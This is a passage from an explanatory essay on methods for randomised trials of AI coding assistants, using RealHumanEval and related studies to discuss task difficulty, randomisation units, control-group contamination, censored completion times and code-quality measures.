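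| Input `col3` | 5.38817 | 4.19195 | 6.8522 | 2.04452 | 8.78117 |
| Input `col4` | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Input `col5` | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Output `col1` | 6 | 15 | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Output `col2` | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Output `col3` | 8.38817 | 9.19195 | 14.8522 | 10.0445 | 18.7812 |

The output table also has two more rows, both with the label 0, that contain only zeros.

There is no explanation of how to get from the input to the output, so participants have to work out the rules. The new `col1` is a running total of the old one: 6, then 6 + 9 = 15, then 15 + 10 = 25. The new `col2` is the old one plus 1. The new `col3` is the sum of the old `col3` and `col4`, so the first entry is 5.38817 + 3 = 8.38817. The last two columns disappear (`col5` plays no part at all), and the two rows of zeros go at the end. One solution is:

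```
def transform_df(df):
    out = pd.DataFrame({
        "col1": df["col1"].cumsum(),
        "col2": df["col2"] + 1,
        "col3": df["col3"] + df["col4"],
    })
    zeros = pd.DataFrame(0, index=[0, 0], columns=out.columns)
    return pd.concat([out, zeros])
```

Mozannar and colleagues left out the instructions so that a model could not get everything right alone. A model could have turned each sentence of written instructions into a line of code. Instead, participants had to find the rules and explain them to the model, which saw neither table in the chat arms. A participant who spotted the running total could ask how to compute one in pandas and learn about `cumsum()`. Participants could also type out both tables and ask the model to find the rules, but the tables contain 46 numbers, and participants' messages were on average shorter than that. Most participants probably worked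 out the rules themselves and asked for help with the syntax.

Hidden tests matter a lot for such a task, because a function that ignored its input and returned the output table would pass if the tests used only the example on the screen. But a test with a different table can be unfair. The example has five rows going in and seven coming out, so the function could be meant to always add two rows of zeros or to fill the table up to seven rows. Adding two is the more natural reading, but a participant can't be sure, and the two readings give different results for a table of six rows. The designers have to either use test tables with five rows or show a second example.

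### Time differences by kind of task

Participants with a model took 26.3% less time than the control group on data manipulation tasks and 17.1% less on editing tasks, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems. Individual tasks within each category showed similar trends. Chat users sent the most messages on data manipulation tasks.

These results make sense because pandas has many functions that are hard to remember, and a one-line question is enough to find the right one. For `even_odd_count`, describing the problem takes about as long as writing the few lines of code, and reading a wrong suggestion takes extra time. Most of the algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the models did not help with the kind of problem that makes up the benchmark, although in the benchmark the model receives the full description.

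Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They preregistered the study's design but not its analysis, and the control arm had only 39 people, about eight per task set. Detecting a difference between two effects also takes about four times the sample needed to detect one effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. For a study of RealHumanEval's size, that would mean nearly a thousand participants.

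If the differences are even roughly right, the average effect of a model depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Suppose that each kind of task takes equally long without a model. A study with equal numbers of the three kinds would then find

$$\frac{-26.3-17.1+11.4}{3}\approx-10.7\%$$

With the same models and participants, a study with only data tasks would find a 26% time saving, while one with only algorithmic problems would find that models slow people down. The saving would disappear if about 70% of the tasks were algorithmic and the rest were data tasks.

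An average over tasks means little unless the mix of tasks resembles some real kind of work. Ideally, researchers would find out how the programmers they care about divide their time and choose tasks in those proportions. Failing that, they can report results separately for each kind of task, so readers can apply their own weights. The mix could also change how the models rank, if one is better at pandas and another at editing.

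### Tasks that current models finish alone

RealHumanEval chose its tasks for models that often failed at them. A current model given both tables from the worked example will most likely write a correct function that implements the rules.

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 tasks for eight software projects that had never been on the internet, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The tasks went beyond small exercises and included adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring old code. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, by now an old model, solved 85% of them on the first attempt and 95% within five attempts. Using unpublished code is therefore no longer enough to make tasks hard for a model.

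Tasks can also become too easy between the study and its publication. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people who make maps for news organisations had to reproduce published maps, using either GitHub Copilot or programs that let them edit a map with the mouse. The researchers chose tasks that people could finish in time with every tool but that no tool could complete alone. The sessions began in August 2025. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same task descriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It completed two of the three tasks alone and the third after two hints from a researcher, which it needed because the browser it used for taking screenshots couldn't display the maps properly.

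When the model can do the whole task, the time a participant needs depends mostly on how soon they hand it over and how carefully they check the result. In the trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers had to write two features with a Python library that was new to them. The assistant could see their code and, according to Anthropic, could produce the correct solution whenever asked. Participants with the assistant were still not significantly faster on average than those without it, although those who delegated the work completely gained some time. A better model could hardly have made a difference in such a study, because the one in use could already produce the solution.

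The results can also fail to show differences in skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that only explained syntax in general terms. Among those with the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

Anthropic had this problem with a timed programming test for job applicants, which allowed AI assistance. According to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, more than 1,000 people took the test, and new Claude models kept catching up with them. Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants, and after Hume made the test harder, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. Colleagues suggested requiring applicants to beat the model by a clear margin. Hume expected this to fail because people spend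 about half of the time understanding the problem, by which point the model is far ahead, and an applicant's best strategy might be to watch it work.

### Longer projects

One remedy is to make the tasks bigger. Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025) used both small and large tasks in *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, a study of four ways of writing prompts. All 36 participants had 70 minutes. Twelve worked on five separate problems from interview-practice sites, while the other 24 had to build software with several interdependent classes, first an online shop and then an app for a home gym.

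For the short problems, the researchers asked several GPT models for solutions and dropped every problem that the models solved almost completely straight away. Ten of the twelve participants still passed all 72 tests, and the other two passed 90% and 92%. Scores this high left little room to find a difference between prompting methods. The screening probably failed because it involved very little interaction, whereas participants typically went back to the model about three times per problem.

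The projects had 228 tests in total, but participants could only start the gym app after passing 121 of the 128 tests for the shop. Total scores ranged from 16 to 121, so nobody passed any tests for the gym app, and the scores were effectively out of 128. The best four participants passed between about 117 and 121 tests, which was again close to the maximum. Letting people move on after, say, 100 tests would have spread out the top scores.

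The participants could also see the tests. Five of the six best gave test code to ChatGPT when something failed, which Hyun and colleagues recommend. Programmers with a test suite do the same at work, but the score then partly measures whether participants thought of it. Hidden tests would have shown whether the code did more than pass the visible ones.

Long tasks cost more per participant and give fewer results. Hyun and colleagues paid $50 for a session of 100 minutes, including the introduction and a survey. RealHumanEval paid $15, or about $3,600 for its 243 participants. At $50 each, that sum would pay for 73 people, or nine in each of the eight arms. Scores on long tasks also vary widely, since one early misunderstanding can waste half an hour, and with one project per person there are no other tasks to average it out. Mozannar and colleagues chose short tasks partly so that they could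 test more models with more people, though they expected a less clear signal than longer tasks would give.

Companies can set more realistic tasks when they study their own staff. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they do at work, and the engineers with AI tools needed significantly less time. But all 96 did the same task, and the researchers warn against assuming that the effect would be as large elsewhere.

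### Vague requirements and existing code

Researchers can make a task's goal less clear instead of making the task longer. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a study in which participants had to add access control to an existing application for managing papers, where any logged-in user could see everything. The instructions didn't specify who should be able to see what, so a model couldn't infer the rules from them, and participants had to decide for themselves.

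Such a task is realistic, but it is hard to score with tests. If the instructions don't settle whether a paper's authors may see its reviews, a test that checks this will fail some reasonable solutions. Even with fairly complete instructions, small details can decide the outcome. On one *IDE-Bench* task, three leading models passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts but never solved the task. Mateega and colleagues suspect that formatting or edge cases caused the failures. Several people can instead grade each solution without knowing which arm it came from, but this takes time, and disagreement between graders adds noise. A less time-consuming compromise is to prepare answers to the likely questions and give them only to participants who ask, so that the tests can check one definite result.

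For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 task templates that combined vague requirements with diagrams, poorly documented old code and business-specific rules. They accepted a template only if one widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions of the task and several other leading models each solved at most one of ten. Software then filled in new numbers, names and settings for each participant, so that nobody could look up or pass on an answer. Participants could see some of the tests, but hidden tests decided the result.

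Each of the 45 participants had up to an hour for each of four tasks, two with Copilot and two without. They solved 28 of 90 tasks with it and 17 of 90 without. Copilot alone solved 0.67%, mostly because of the rule for accepting tasks, so that figure is not a finding about models in general. The difference between 28 and 17 is a real result, but participants spent up to 180 hours solving those 45 tasks, whereas RealHumanEval's 243 participants completed 888 in about 142 hours. On the hardest third of the tasks, people without Copilot solved only two of 30, which is close to zero. The study compared one model with none, and each further model would need a similar amount of data.

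A study built on tasks that models fail measures how much a model helps with work it can't do alone, but models may now be able to do much of a programmer's ordinary work without help. Luo and colleagues also point out that tasks which need a human today may not need one for long. They tested models from the first half of 2025, so another team would have to recheck all 45 templates before using them.

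Existing code can make even a clearly described task harder, because the programmer has to find out what the code requires. In RealHumanEval's login task, for example, participants complete a class that stores user names and hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that the originals can't easily be recovered. The description allows any hashing technique, but the class also contains a method that participants may not change. It hashes the password again at login and compares the result with the stored one. A hashing function that mixes in new random data each time, as security experts usually recommend, would therefore lock every user out. In the chat arms, the model didn't have this information unless the participant noticed the problem and mentioned it.

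An agent that reads the whole project would notice this, so today the code would have to be much larger, or depend on facts that aren't in it. Participants then need a long time to learn the code before they can start, and that time varies a lot between people. Researchers can recruit people who already know the code, but there are rarely many of them. They can also let programmers bring their own tasks, which requires a different way of randomising.

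Hume first replaced the hiring test with another realistic optimisation problem, but Claude solved it, probably because engineers had written so much about similar ones. He then gave up on realism and wrote puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language, which his colleagues could solve but Claude failed. Such puzzles work for ranking applicants, but in a comparison of code models they would mostly measure how well each model handles an unfamiliar language, which few programmers need.

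Researchers can also add a second part to a short task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, participants built a game and then had to extend it. Those with the agent had produced more accurate first versions, but they did no better on the extension. A second part adds only a little time per person, and it tests whether the first part left people with code they can work on. Researchers still need to decide whether participants may use the model for the extension, because participants with a strong enough agent could delegate that too.

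Researchers have to run the strongest current model on each task without human help, giving it the full description and several attempts, just before the study and again at the end. If the model solves a task, they can keep it in the study but should report its results separately, because the time participants spend on it mainly reflects how quickly they delegate it to the model.

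## Recruiting programmers and assigning them to models

Researchers have to decide whether to assign a model at random for each participant, each task, or each suggestion.

RealHumanEval randomly assigned each participant to one arm for the whole session. This lets researchers detect changes that develop over the 35 minutes, such as how much people come to trust the model's suggestions. But each person counts as only one independent observation, however many tasks they finish. Tasks took 358 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so differences between people can easily hide a 60-second effect.

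If researchers randomly assign a model for each task, every person works in several arms, and differences between people affect the comparison much less. But what someone learns in one task carries over to the next.

Randomizing each suggestion separately gives far more data. RealHumanEval did this for the length limit, and Copilot Arena does it for the model. Participants in RealHumanEval's autocomplete arms saw roughly 50 to 70 suggestions each, so even a small study makes thousands of random draws. But this method only measures programmers' immediate reactions to suggestions. If suggestions from three models appear during a six-minute task, nobody can tell which model saved time. One model's suggestions can also affect how programmers respond to another's, because a programmer who has just deleted a bad suggestion may ignore a good one from a different model.

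| Unit of randomisation | What researchers can detect | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Speed, success, learning, fatigue, overall opinion | Small effects, unless many people take part |
| Task | Speed and success on a task | Slow changes, which spill over into later tasks |
| Suggestion | Whether people accept a suggestion and keep it | Time saved over a whole task |

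Colleagues in a company share code and show each other what their assistant can do, so a single participant may be too small a unit to randomise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups in such cases.

### One model per person or several

In a between-subjects design like RealHumanEval's, each participant works in only one arm. In a within-subjects design, each participant works in several arms, so researchers can compare the same person's results across arms.

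Suppose Ana needs 4 minutes for a typical task and Ben needs 10, and a model would save each of them one minute. If Ben happens to get the model and Ana doesn't, he takes 9 minutes and she takes 4, so the model appears to add five minutes. Chance differences in skill like this even out only when there are many participants. If Ana and Ben each do one task with the model and a similar one without it, both are a minute faster with it, and the difference in their skill doesn't affect the comparison.

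Participants speed up as they get used to the interface (a learning effect) or slow down as they get tired. The position of a task in the session therefore affects the result, which is called an order effect. One arm can also influence performance in the next, which researchers call carry-over. For example, a participant who learns about `cumsum()` from a chat model can still use it in a later task without the model.

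Carry-over can make a model look more or less useful than it is. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, everyone took a quiz without AI after the programming tasks, and those who had worked with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27. If having used the assistant also made them slower at a later task without AI, the assistant would look more useful than it was. Carry-over went the other way for some participants in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. Among the less educated participants, those who had used AI did better on these questions by 0.17 standard deviations.

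Reversing the order for half the participants removes a simple order effect but only halves the carry-over from AI-assisted to unaided work, because half the participants still use the assistant first.

With more than two arms, researchers can use a Latin square, a table in which every model appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is one for models A, B and C and three blocks of tasks, with participants randomly divided into three groups:

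| | Task block 1 | Task block 2 | Task block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each model is used once in every block and once by every group, so all three are affected equally if block 3 is hard, if everyone is tired by then, or if group 2 happens to contain slow programmers.

The square does not balance carry-over. B comes straight after A in groups 1 and 3, but A never comes straight after B, so any lasting effect of A falls mostly on B. Adding three groups with the orders C B A, A C B and B A C fixes the imbalance, since each model then follows each of the others equally often. The remaining carry-over is harmless if all the models leave people with about the same knowledge and habits, which is more plausible for three similar models than for a comparison between a model and no model.

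*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a within-subjects study in which each participant did one task with Copilot and another without AI. The researchers varied the order of the two tasks and which one was done with Copilot, giving four combinations. They assigned participants in blocks of four, with each combination appearing once per block in random order. This keeps the groups the same size and spreads them evenly over the recruitment period.

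Mozannar and colleagues assigned each participant to a single arm because their sessions were short and they wanted to avoid switching between arms. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so with the square above, a typical participant would have finished about one task per model.

### RealHumanEval's participants

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 263 participants through university mailing lists and social media. Participants had to be adults living in the United States and answer a simple Python question correctly. The researchers told them that the $15 gift card depended only on effort. Of the final 243 participants, 80% were computer science students, 11% worked in software development and 7% worked in AI. Two thirds used AI for programming at least once a week, and 11% had never used it for programming.

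The mix of participants affects the result because a model may help some people more than others. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, the assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. A study whose participants are 80% students may likewise find a different average effect from a study of experienced engineers.

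Mozannar and colleagues planned to have 50 people per arm but couldn't find enough in time. Each model arm had about 25 to 35 people and the control arm had 39, so they pooled the autocomplete and chat arms of each model. With so few people, chance can easily put most of the experienced programmers in one arm. They made sure that experience was roughly equal across the arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratified assignment for this purpose in studies with fewer than 500 people. Researchers measure programming skill and experience with AI beforehand, sort participants into similar groups, and randomise within each group.

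The rule that removed 20 people for completing no task, or for writing no code for 15 minutes, can bias the comparison because both things happen after assignment, so the model can affect who stays in. Suppose two arms each have 40 people, four of them beginners. The beginners solve one task each with the model and none without it, and everyone else solves four tasks in either arm. The rule then removes the four beginners from the control arm only. The control arm averages 4 tasks and the model arm averages 148/40 = 3.7, so the model appears to hold people back even though it helped the beginners and made no difference to anyone else.

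Any bias from excluding 20 of 263 people is probably small, but the differences between the arms in completed tasks were small too. It would be safer to keep everyone and count the beginners as having solved zero tasks. Researchers can also report how many people each arm lost. Cruces and colleagues reported that 64% of the people assigned to AI finished the experiment, compared with 66% of those assigned to the control group.

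Assigning people as late as possible also reduces dropout caused by the assignment. In the Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, all the engineers filled in a questionnaire and learned to use the AI tools before the random assignment. Anyone who dropped out during those steps did not yet know their arm, so it could not have been the reason.

### The arm that came later

GPT-4o came out after the study had begun, so Mozannar and colleagues recruited participants for its arm separately and later. They therefore did not randomly assign participants between GPT-4o and the control arm.

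A comparison between GPT-4o and any other arm therefore also reflects whatever else differed between the two periods. The later volunteers may have come from other mailing lists, had more time because term was over, or had more practice with chat models, which many students were learning to use at the time. Any of these could make them faster or slower, and the published figures can't separate these effects from the model's. Adjusting for experience only helps with differences that the researchers measured.

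One of the paper's more surprising findings depends on the GPT-4o arm, which was added late. Participants with GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those with the GPT-3.5 chat model, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that higher benchmark scores may eventually stop translating into practical benefit. That could be true, but GPT-4o may also have been more helpful and the programmers assigned to it slower to begin with.

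To avoid the problem, researchers can reopen some of the old arms when they add a new one. If 60 more volunteers come forward, researchers can randomly assign 20 to the new model, 20 to GPT-3.5 and 20 to the control arm, then compare the new model only with the other two new groups. Twenty more gift cards for GPT-3.5 would have cost $300. The bigger drawback is that volunteers were already scarce, and two thirds of the new ones would no longer go to the new model. But 20 comparable people on each side are more useful than 30 who may not be comparable.

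The same applies to studies that fill their arms one after another, perhaps because one model is ready first. All the arms need to run at the same time. Assigning participants in small blocks, as in the security study, fills the arms at about the same rate, so they stay close in size even if recruitment stops early.

### Checking that participants can program

Researchers who recruit strangers online have long had to check that they can program. *Do you really code?* describes a 2021 test of 16 screening questions on 249 people, some of whom were verified programmers. The researchers recommended only six of the questions, with time limits.

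Those questions were written before ChatGPT, which now lets people with no programming knowledge answer them in seconds. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) therefore switched to practical questions that applicants had to answer in their own words. *Engagement in Code Review* describes a similar procedure from 2025 on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants that doesn't check the skills they claim. Applicants had to complete a programming task, answer a critical-thinking question and describe a problem they had solved themselves. The researchers used ChatGPT to check the answers for AI-generated text and then read them. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) still used the older method, screening people on Prolific with three questions about simple pseudocode.

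A current model can also invent a convincing story about fixing a bug, so written answers no longer prove much. RealHumanEval's Python question doesn't prove much either, although students on a computer science mailing list are at least likely to know some Python. Watching people program for a few minutes is more reliable, either over a shared screen or in the study's own editor with keystrokes recorded. Shen and Tamkin had everyone do a short warm-up exercise without AI, which also measured each person's speed before the main task so that they could account for it in the analysis.

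If people who can't program pass the screening, random assignment spreads them across all the arms, so the comparison is still fair, but it includes people the study isn't about. Non-programmers may solve nothing without a model and several tasks with one, which would make the model look far more useful than it is to programmers.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

Participants in the control arm might use an outside model, which researchers call contamination. RealHumanEval banned all outside resources, including Google and ChatGPT, and its editor blocked pasted text. Participants could still retype an answer from a phone, which would be easy because most of the tasks need only a few lines of code.

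There is some evidence that most of the control group did their own work. They added about half as many comments to their code as the people with autocomplete, and code from a model tends to contain a lot of comments. But a person who retypes a model's answer would probably leave the comments out.

How often people cheat depends heavily on the task and where researchers recruit participants. The largest body of evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the records of their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of these submissions. Two thirds of them had used it at least once, but 5% accounted for 64% of the cases. The true share may be higher, since three quarters of the workers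 also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories.

Most of the submissions did not involve programming, though. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and programming experiments are usually both. Chatbots are also good at programming. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, with 39 programmers from an online platform, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with 107 people and strict warnings, about 25% still did. This stopped only when the researchers moved to another platform and recorded participants' screens, so either change could have been responsible.

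Blocking copy and paste is weak protection against participants using a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and looked for signs of language model use, mainly in what respondents copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific, but 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older site for small paid jobs. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% may still have used a model. Keystroke records were missing from 14% of the responses, which suggests that some people had switched off the page's scripts, something programmers are more likely than most to know how to do.

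Other common warning signs don't work well either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% had noticed language model use in their own crowdsourced data. Unusually fast completion was one of the two signs they looked for most often. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected were no faster than the others, and their median time was longer. Switching to another browser tab was also a poor sign, because people switch tabs for many reasons.

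To detect AI use, Cruces and colleagues saved each answer once a minute and searched for traces of a chatbot's formatting and for sudden jumps in length among people who had left the page. On this evidence, about 13% of the control group had probably used AI, even though the instructions forbade it. The same check would work in RealHumanEval, which saved the whole file every 15 seconds, because even a fast typist can add only a few lines in that time. The check would not catch someone who retypes an answer at normal speed.

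Contamination makes a model look less useful than it is. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, 84% of the AI group and about 13% of the control group used AI, a difference of 71 percentage points rather than 100. If an assistant saves everyone who uses it 100 seconds, an experiment with those rates would measure an average saving of 71 seconds.

Moving control participants who used AI into the AI group undoes the randomisation. People who break the rule may be the ones who found the task hardest or who are most used to working with AI, so moving them changes the make-up of both groups. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports reclassifying the solution of one control participant who admitted using AI, though a single case makes little difference. Keeping everyone in their assigned group, called an intention-to-treat analysis, underestimates the effect of AI, but this bias is easy to understand.

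People can also break the no-AI rule by accident. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, a 2026 experiment, ten programmers worked on unfamiliar code, half of them without AI. One person in the no-AI group twice opened an AI summary on a search page by mistake. Researchers who forbid AI but allow web searches now have to deal with search engines that offer AI summaries unprompted.

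### What to compare a model with

RealHumanEval's control participants had no model, search engine or question-and-answer sites. The comparison therefore measures how much a model helps someone working from memory alone, which probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. Much of the model's help with data manipulation tasks may have been in finding pandas functions, which participants could also have found with a search engine.

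Another option is to let the control group keep their usual tools. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, control participants could search the web and use the programming forum Stack Overflow, so the experiment measured what Copilot added to the way programmers worked in 2022. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, cites a definition of human uplift studies that also compares AI with existing tools, such as internet search.

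Most programmers' usual tools now include a language model, however. If the control group uses those tools, the study measures what a new assistant adds for people who already have one, which is what an employer deciding whether to buy it would want to know. A new assistant may be very good and still show no effect because it is no better than what people already use. Researchers therefore have to record which tools the control group used, and the result will become outdated quickly as those tools improve.

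Results from a control group without AI are harder to interpret when its members normally use AI, because they have to work in an unfamiliar way. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting only non-users. *Dear Diary* describes a workplace trial of Copilot (2024) in which some engineers who had never used it received access and others went without generative AI for three weeks. A third group, who already had Copilot, kept using it. This shows what happens when non-users start to use Copilot, but non-users are becoming rarer. The existing users had chosen the tool themselves, so comparing them with the other groups would not be a randomised comparison.

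For choosing between models, the best control is usually an older model. The arm without AI is unnecessary, because it cancels out:

$$T_{\text{new}}-T_{\text{old}}=(T_{\text{new}}-T_{\text{none}})-(T_{\text{old}}-T_{\text{none}})$$

T is the average time per task in each arm. RealHumanEval's control group took about 400 seconds. People with CodeLlama-34b were 64 seconds faster, and people with CodeLlama-7b were 10 seconds slower. People with the larger model were therefore 74 seconds faster than people with the smaller one, and this difference doesn't depend on the control group's time. To compare only the models, the researchers could have divided the 39 control participants among the seven model arms, adding five or six people to each.

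Without the control arm, though, the study would not have shown that CodeLlama-7b saved no time. A company needs to know this when it is deciding whether to use AI for some kind of work, but not when it already uses an assistant and wants to know whether a newer model is better.

Comparing two models has practical advantages too. Nobody has to work without AI, so participants have less reason to cheat, and the study can include developers who would refuse to work without it. The researchers can also hide which model each person has, whereas people always notice when they have none. But the difference between two good models is smaller than the difference between either one and no model, so the study needs more participants to detect it.

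Outside models can still distort the result, because people with the weaker model have more reason to look for a better one. Suppose tasks take 10 minutes with the old model and 8 with the new one. If a fifth of the old model's group secretly uses the new one, the group averages 9.6 minutes, and the measured gain falls from 2 minutes to 1.6. Screen recordings are still useful for catching this, but participants will probably find it easier to stick to one assistant than to do without any.

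## Measuring speed, success, quality and experience

RealHumanEval measures performance by the time a participant takes to solve a task and the number of tasks a participant solves in 35 minutes. Participants also rated how hard the work was and how much the assistant helped. Other researchers measure the quality of the code or test what people have learned. Random assignment does not guarantee that any of these measures is valid.

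### Time to success

Only solved tasks have a time to success, and this can distort the average. In an invented example, a group without AI solves six tasks in 300 seconds each and gives up on two harder ones. A group with AI solves the same six in 250 seconds each, and also solves the two harder ones in 600 seconds each. Its average is

$$\frac{6\times 250+2\times 600}{8}=337.5\text{ seconds}$$

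The group with AI therefore looks 37.5 seconds slower, although it was 50 seconds faster on every task that both groups solved. Conversely, a model that leaves people stuck on hard tasks looks faster than it should, because the unsolved tasks drop out of the average.

In RealHumanEval a lot of time may have dropped out like this. At 3.6 solved tasks of about 358 seconds each, the average participant spent roughly 21 of the 35 minutes on tasks that they solved. Most of the other 14 minutes probably went into tasks that they never solved. Mozannar and colleagues did correct for differences between the five task sets by rescaling each result:

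$$M^{z}_{i,t}=\frac{M_{i,t}-\mu_{M,t}}{\sigma_{M,t}}$$

Here M is the result of participant i on task set t, such as the average time, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for everyone who had that set. This corrects for some sets being harder than others, but not for people with the same set solving different tasks from it.

One remedy is to treat the times for unsolved tasks as censored, meaning that they are known only to be longer than some value. If the group without AI gave up on each of the harder tasks after 900 seconds, its average time for all eight tasks is at least 450 seconds, so the group with AI is clearly faster. The group with AI also has the lower median time, 250 seconds versus 300, and medians don't depend on the unknown times as long as people solve more than half of the tasks.

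When people stop at different times, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. It estimates the share of people who would still not have solved the task after t seconds:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

To estimate the share of people who have not solved a task by a given time, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together 1 − d/n for each time up to then at which someone solved it, where d is the number who solved it at that time and n is the number still working just before. Suppose three of five people solve a task, after 200, 300 and 500 seconds, and the session ends for the other two after 250 and 600 seconds. The estimated share without a solution is 4/5 × 2/3 = 53% after 300 seconds and half of that, 27%, after 500. The estimated median time is 500 seconds, when the share first falls below half, while the median of the three recorded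 solution times is 300.

The method assumes that people who stop early would have done about as well as those who carried on. That is plausible when the session runs out of time, but less so when people press a skip button like RealHumanEval's, because they are probably stuck. It is safer to assume that participants would not have solved the tasks they skipped.

Unfinished tasks can affect comparisons of speed, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where programmers learned the Python library Trio. In the last pilot, 90% of the people with AI finished both tasks within 35 minutes, compared with 60% of those without it, and the AI group was significantly faster (p = 0.03). Screen recordings showed that several people in the control group had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to the library, so the researchers added hints. In the main experiment, all 26 people with AI and 22 of the 26 without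 it finished, and the difference in time was no longer significant (p = 0.39). If the four who did not finish were counted as taking 35 minutes but would have needed 45, the control group's average is 1.5 minutes too low.

A second remedy is to compare times within each task, which gives the correct 50 seconds in the invented example. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because if a model enables weaker programmers to solve a task they otherwise couldn't, their slow solutions still make the model look slower on that task.

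Researchers can also combine speed and success in one number, but they still have to decide how to score failure. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 people to find errors planted in short programs, and divided each person's time by the number of errors found. For anyone who found none, they used the whole time. Someone who gives up after 40 seconds without finding anything therefore scores 40, which is better than the 50 scored by someone who finds all four errors in 200 seconds.

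Each of these choices can change the result, so researchers should make them before they see the data. RealHumanEval did not preregister its analysis, so readers can't tell whether the same measure of time would have been chosen in advance.

### Tasks completed

Counting solved tasks avoids the problem of missing times, because an unsolved task adds nothing to the count. In RealHumanEval, no arm differed significantly from the control group in the number of tasks completed. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short, given how long each task took. People with a model did attempt more tasks.

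The arithmetic supports this explanation. The largest average saving was 78 seconds per task, with GPT-3.5. Over 3.6 tasks that is less than five minutes, too little for the average participant to solve another one. Most people would have ended the session partway through an extra task and received no credit for it. The extra tasks may also have been harder, in which case a longer session would have added little, but the published averages are not enough to tell.

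Dividing tasks into smaller steps makes the count more sensitive. Weber and colleagues gave each of their 24 participants three tasks of about 15 minutes: analysing the text of a web page, converting a table of car production data and adding text to a PDF. Each person did one task with Copilot's autocomplete, one with a GPT-3 chat assistant and one with only a web browser. The researchers split every task into small requirements that built on each other, and counted how many each participant implemented per minute. Participants implemented about 65% more per minute with either assistant than with the browser alone. This gain was clear with only a tenth as many participants as RealHumanEval had, though the within-subjects design also helped.

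An implemented requirement may be incorrect, however. One participant finished a task in just under four minutes by copying the feature descriptions into Copilot and, as far as the researchers could tell, did not check the result thoroughly. Counting implemented requirements per minute gives this approach a high score, so the count needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

### Quality of the code

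Weber and colleagues measured quality by the share of implemented requirements that passed tests and by the Maintainability Index, a score based on properties of the code such as its number of possible paths. Neither measure differed significantly between the three conditions, and the median index was about 73 in each. With 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The programs were also only 45 to 135 lines long, and code of that size is rarely hard to maintain.

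Tests can only check for problems their writers thought of. RealHumanEval accepted a solution if it passed a set of hidden tests, and participants could submit as often as they liked. Participants with a model could have kept submitting new suggestions until one passed, but this was probably rare, since the average number of submissions was similar in all arms.

Its login task shows a more serious limitation. A secure hashing function that adds random data each time fails the task because it locks users out, while a fast, outdated one that attackers can easily crack would presumably pass. A model that follows good security practice could therefore score worse on this task than one that doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover insecure code. A separate security check can make a model look better or worse than the tests do. In an experiment by Sandoval and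 colleagues, which Weber and colleagues summarise, Copilot did not increase the rate of severe security bugs among programmers using C.

Graders can assess things that tests miss, if they agree with each other. For the game that participants built in *(Im)Paired Programming*, the researchers turned the instructions into 15 rules, such as whether the page is centred, and kept the list hidden. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each submission followed each rule. As a check, two of the researchers graded 20 submissions themselves and agreed on 98% of the rules. The model's agreement with one of them was 0.96 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

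$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

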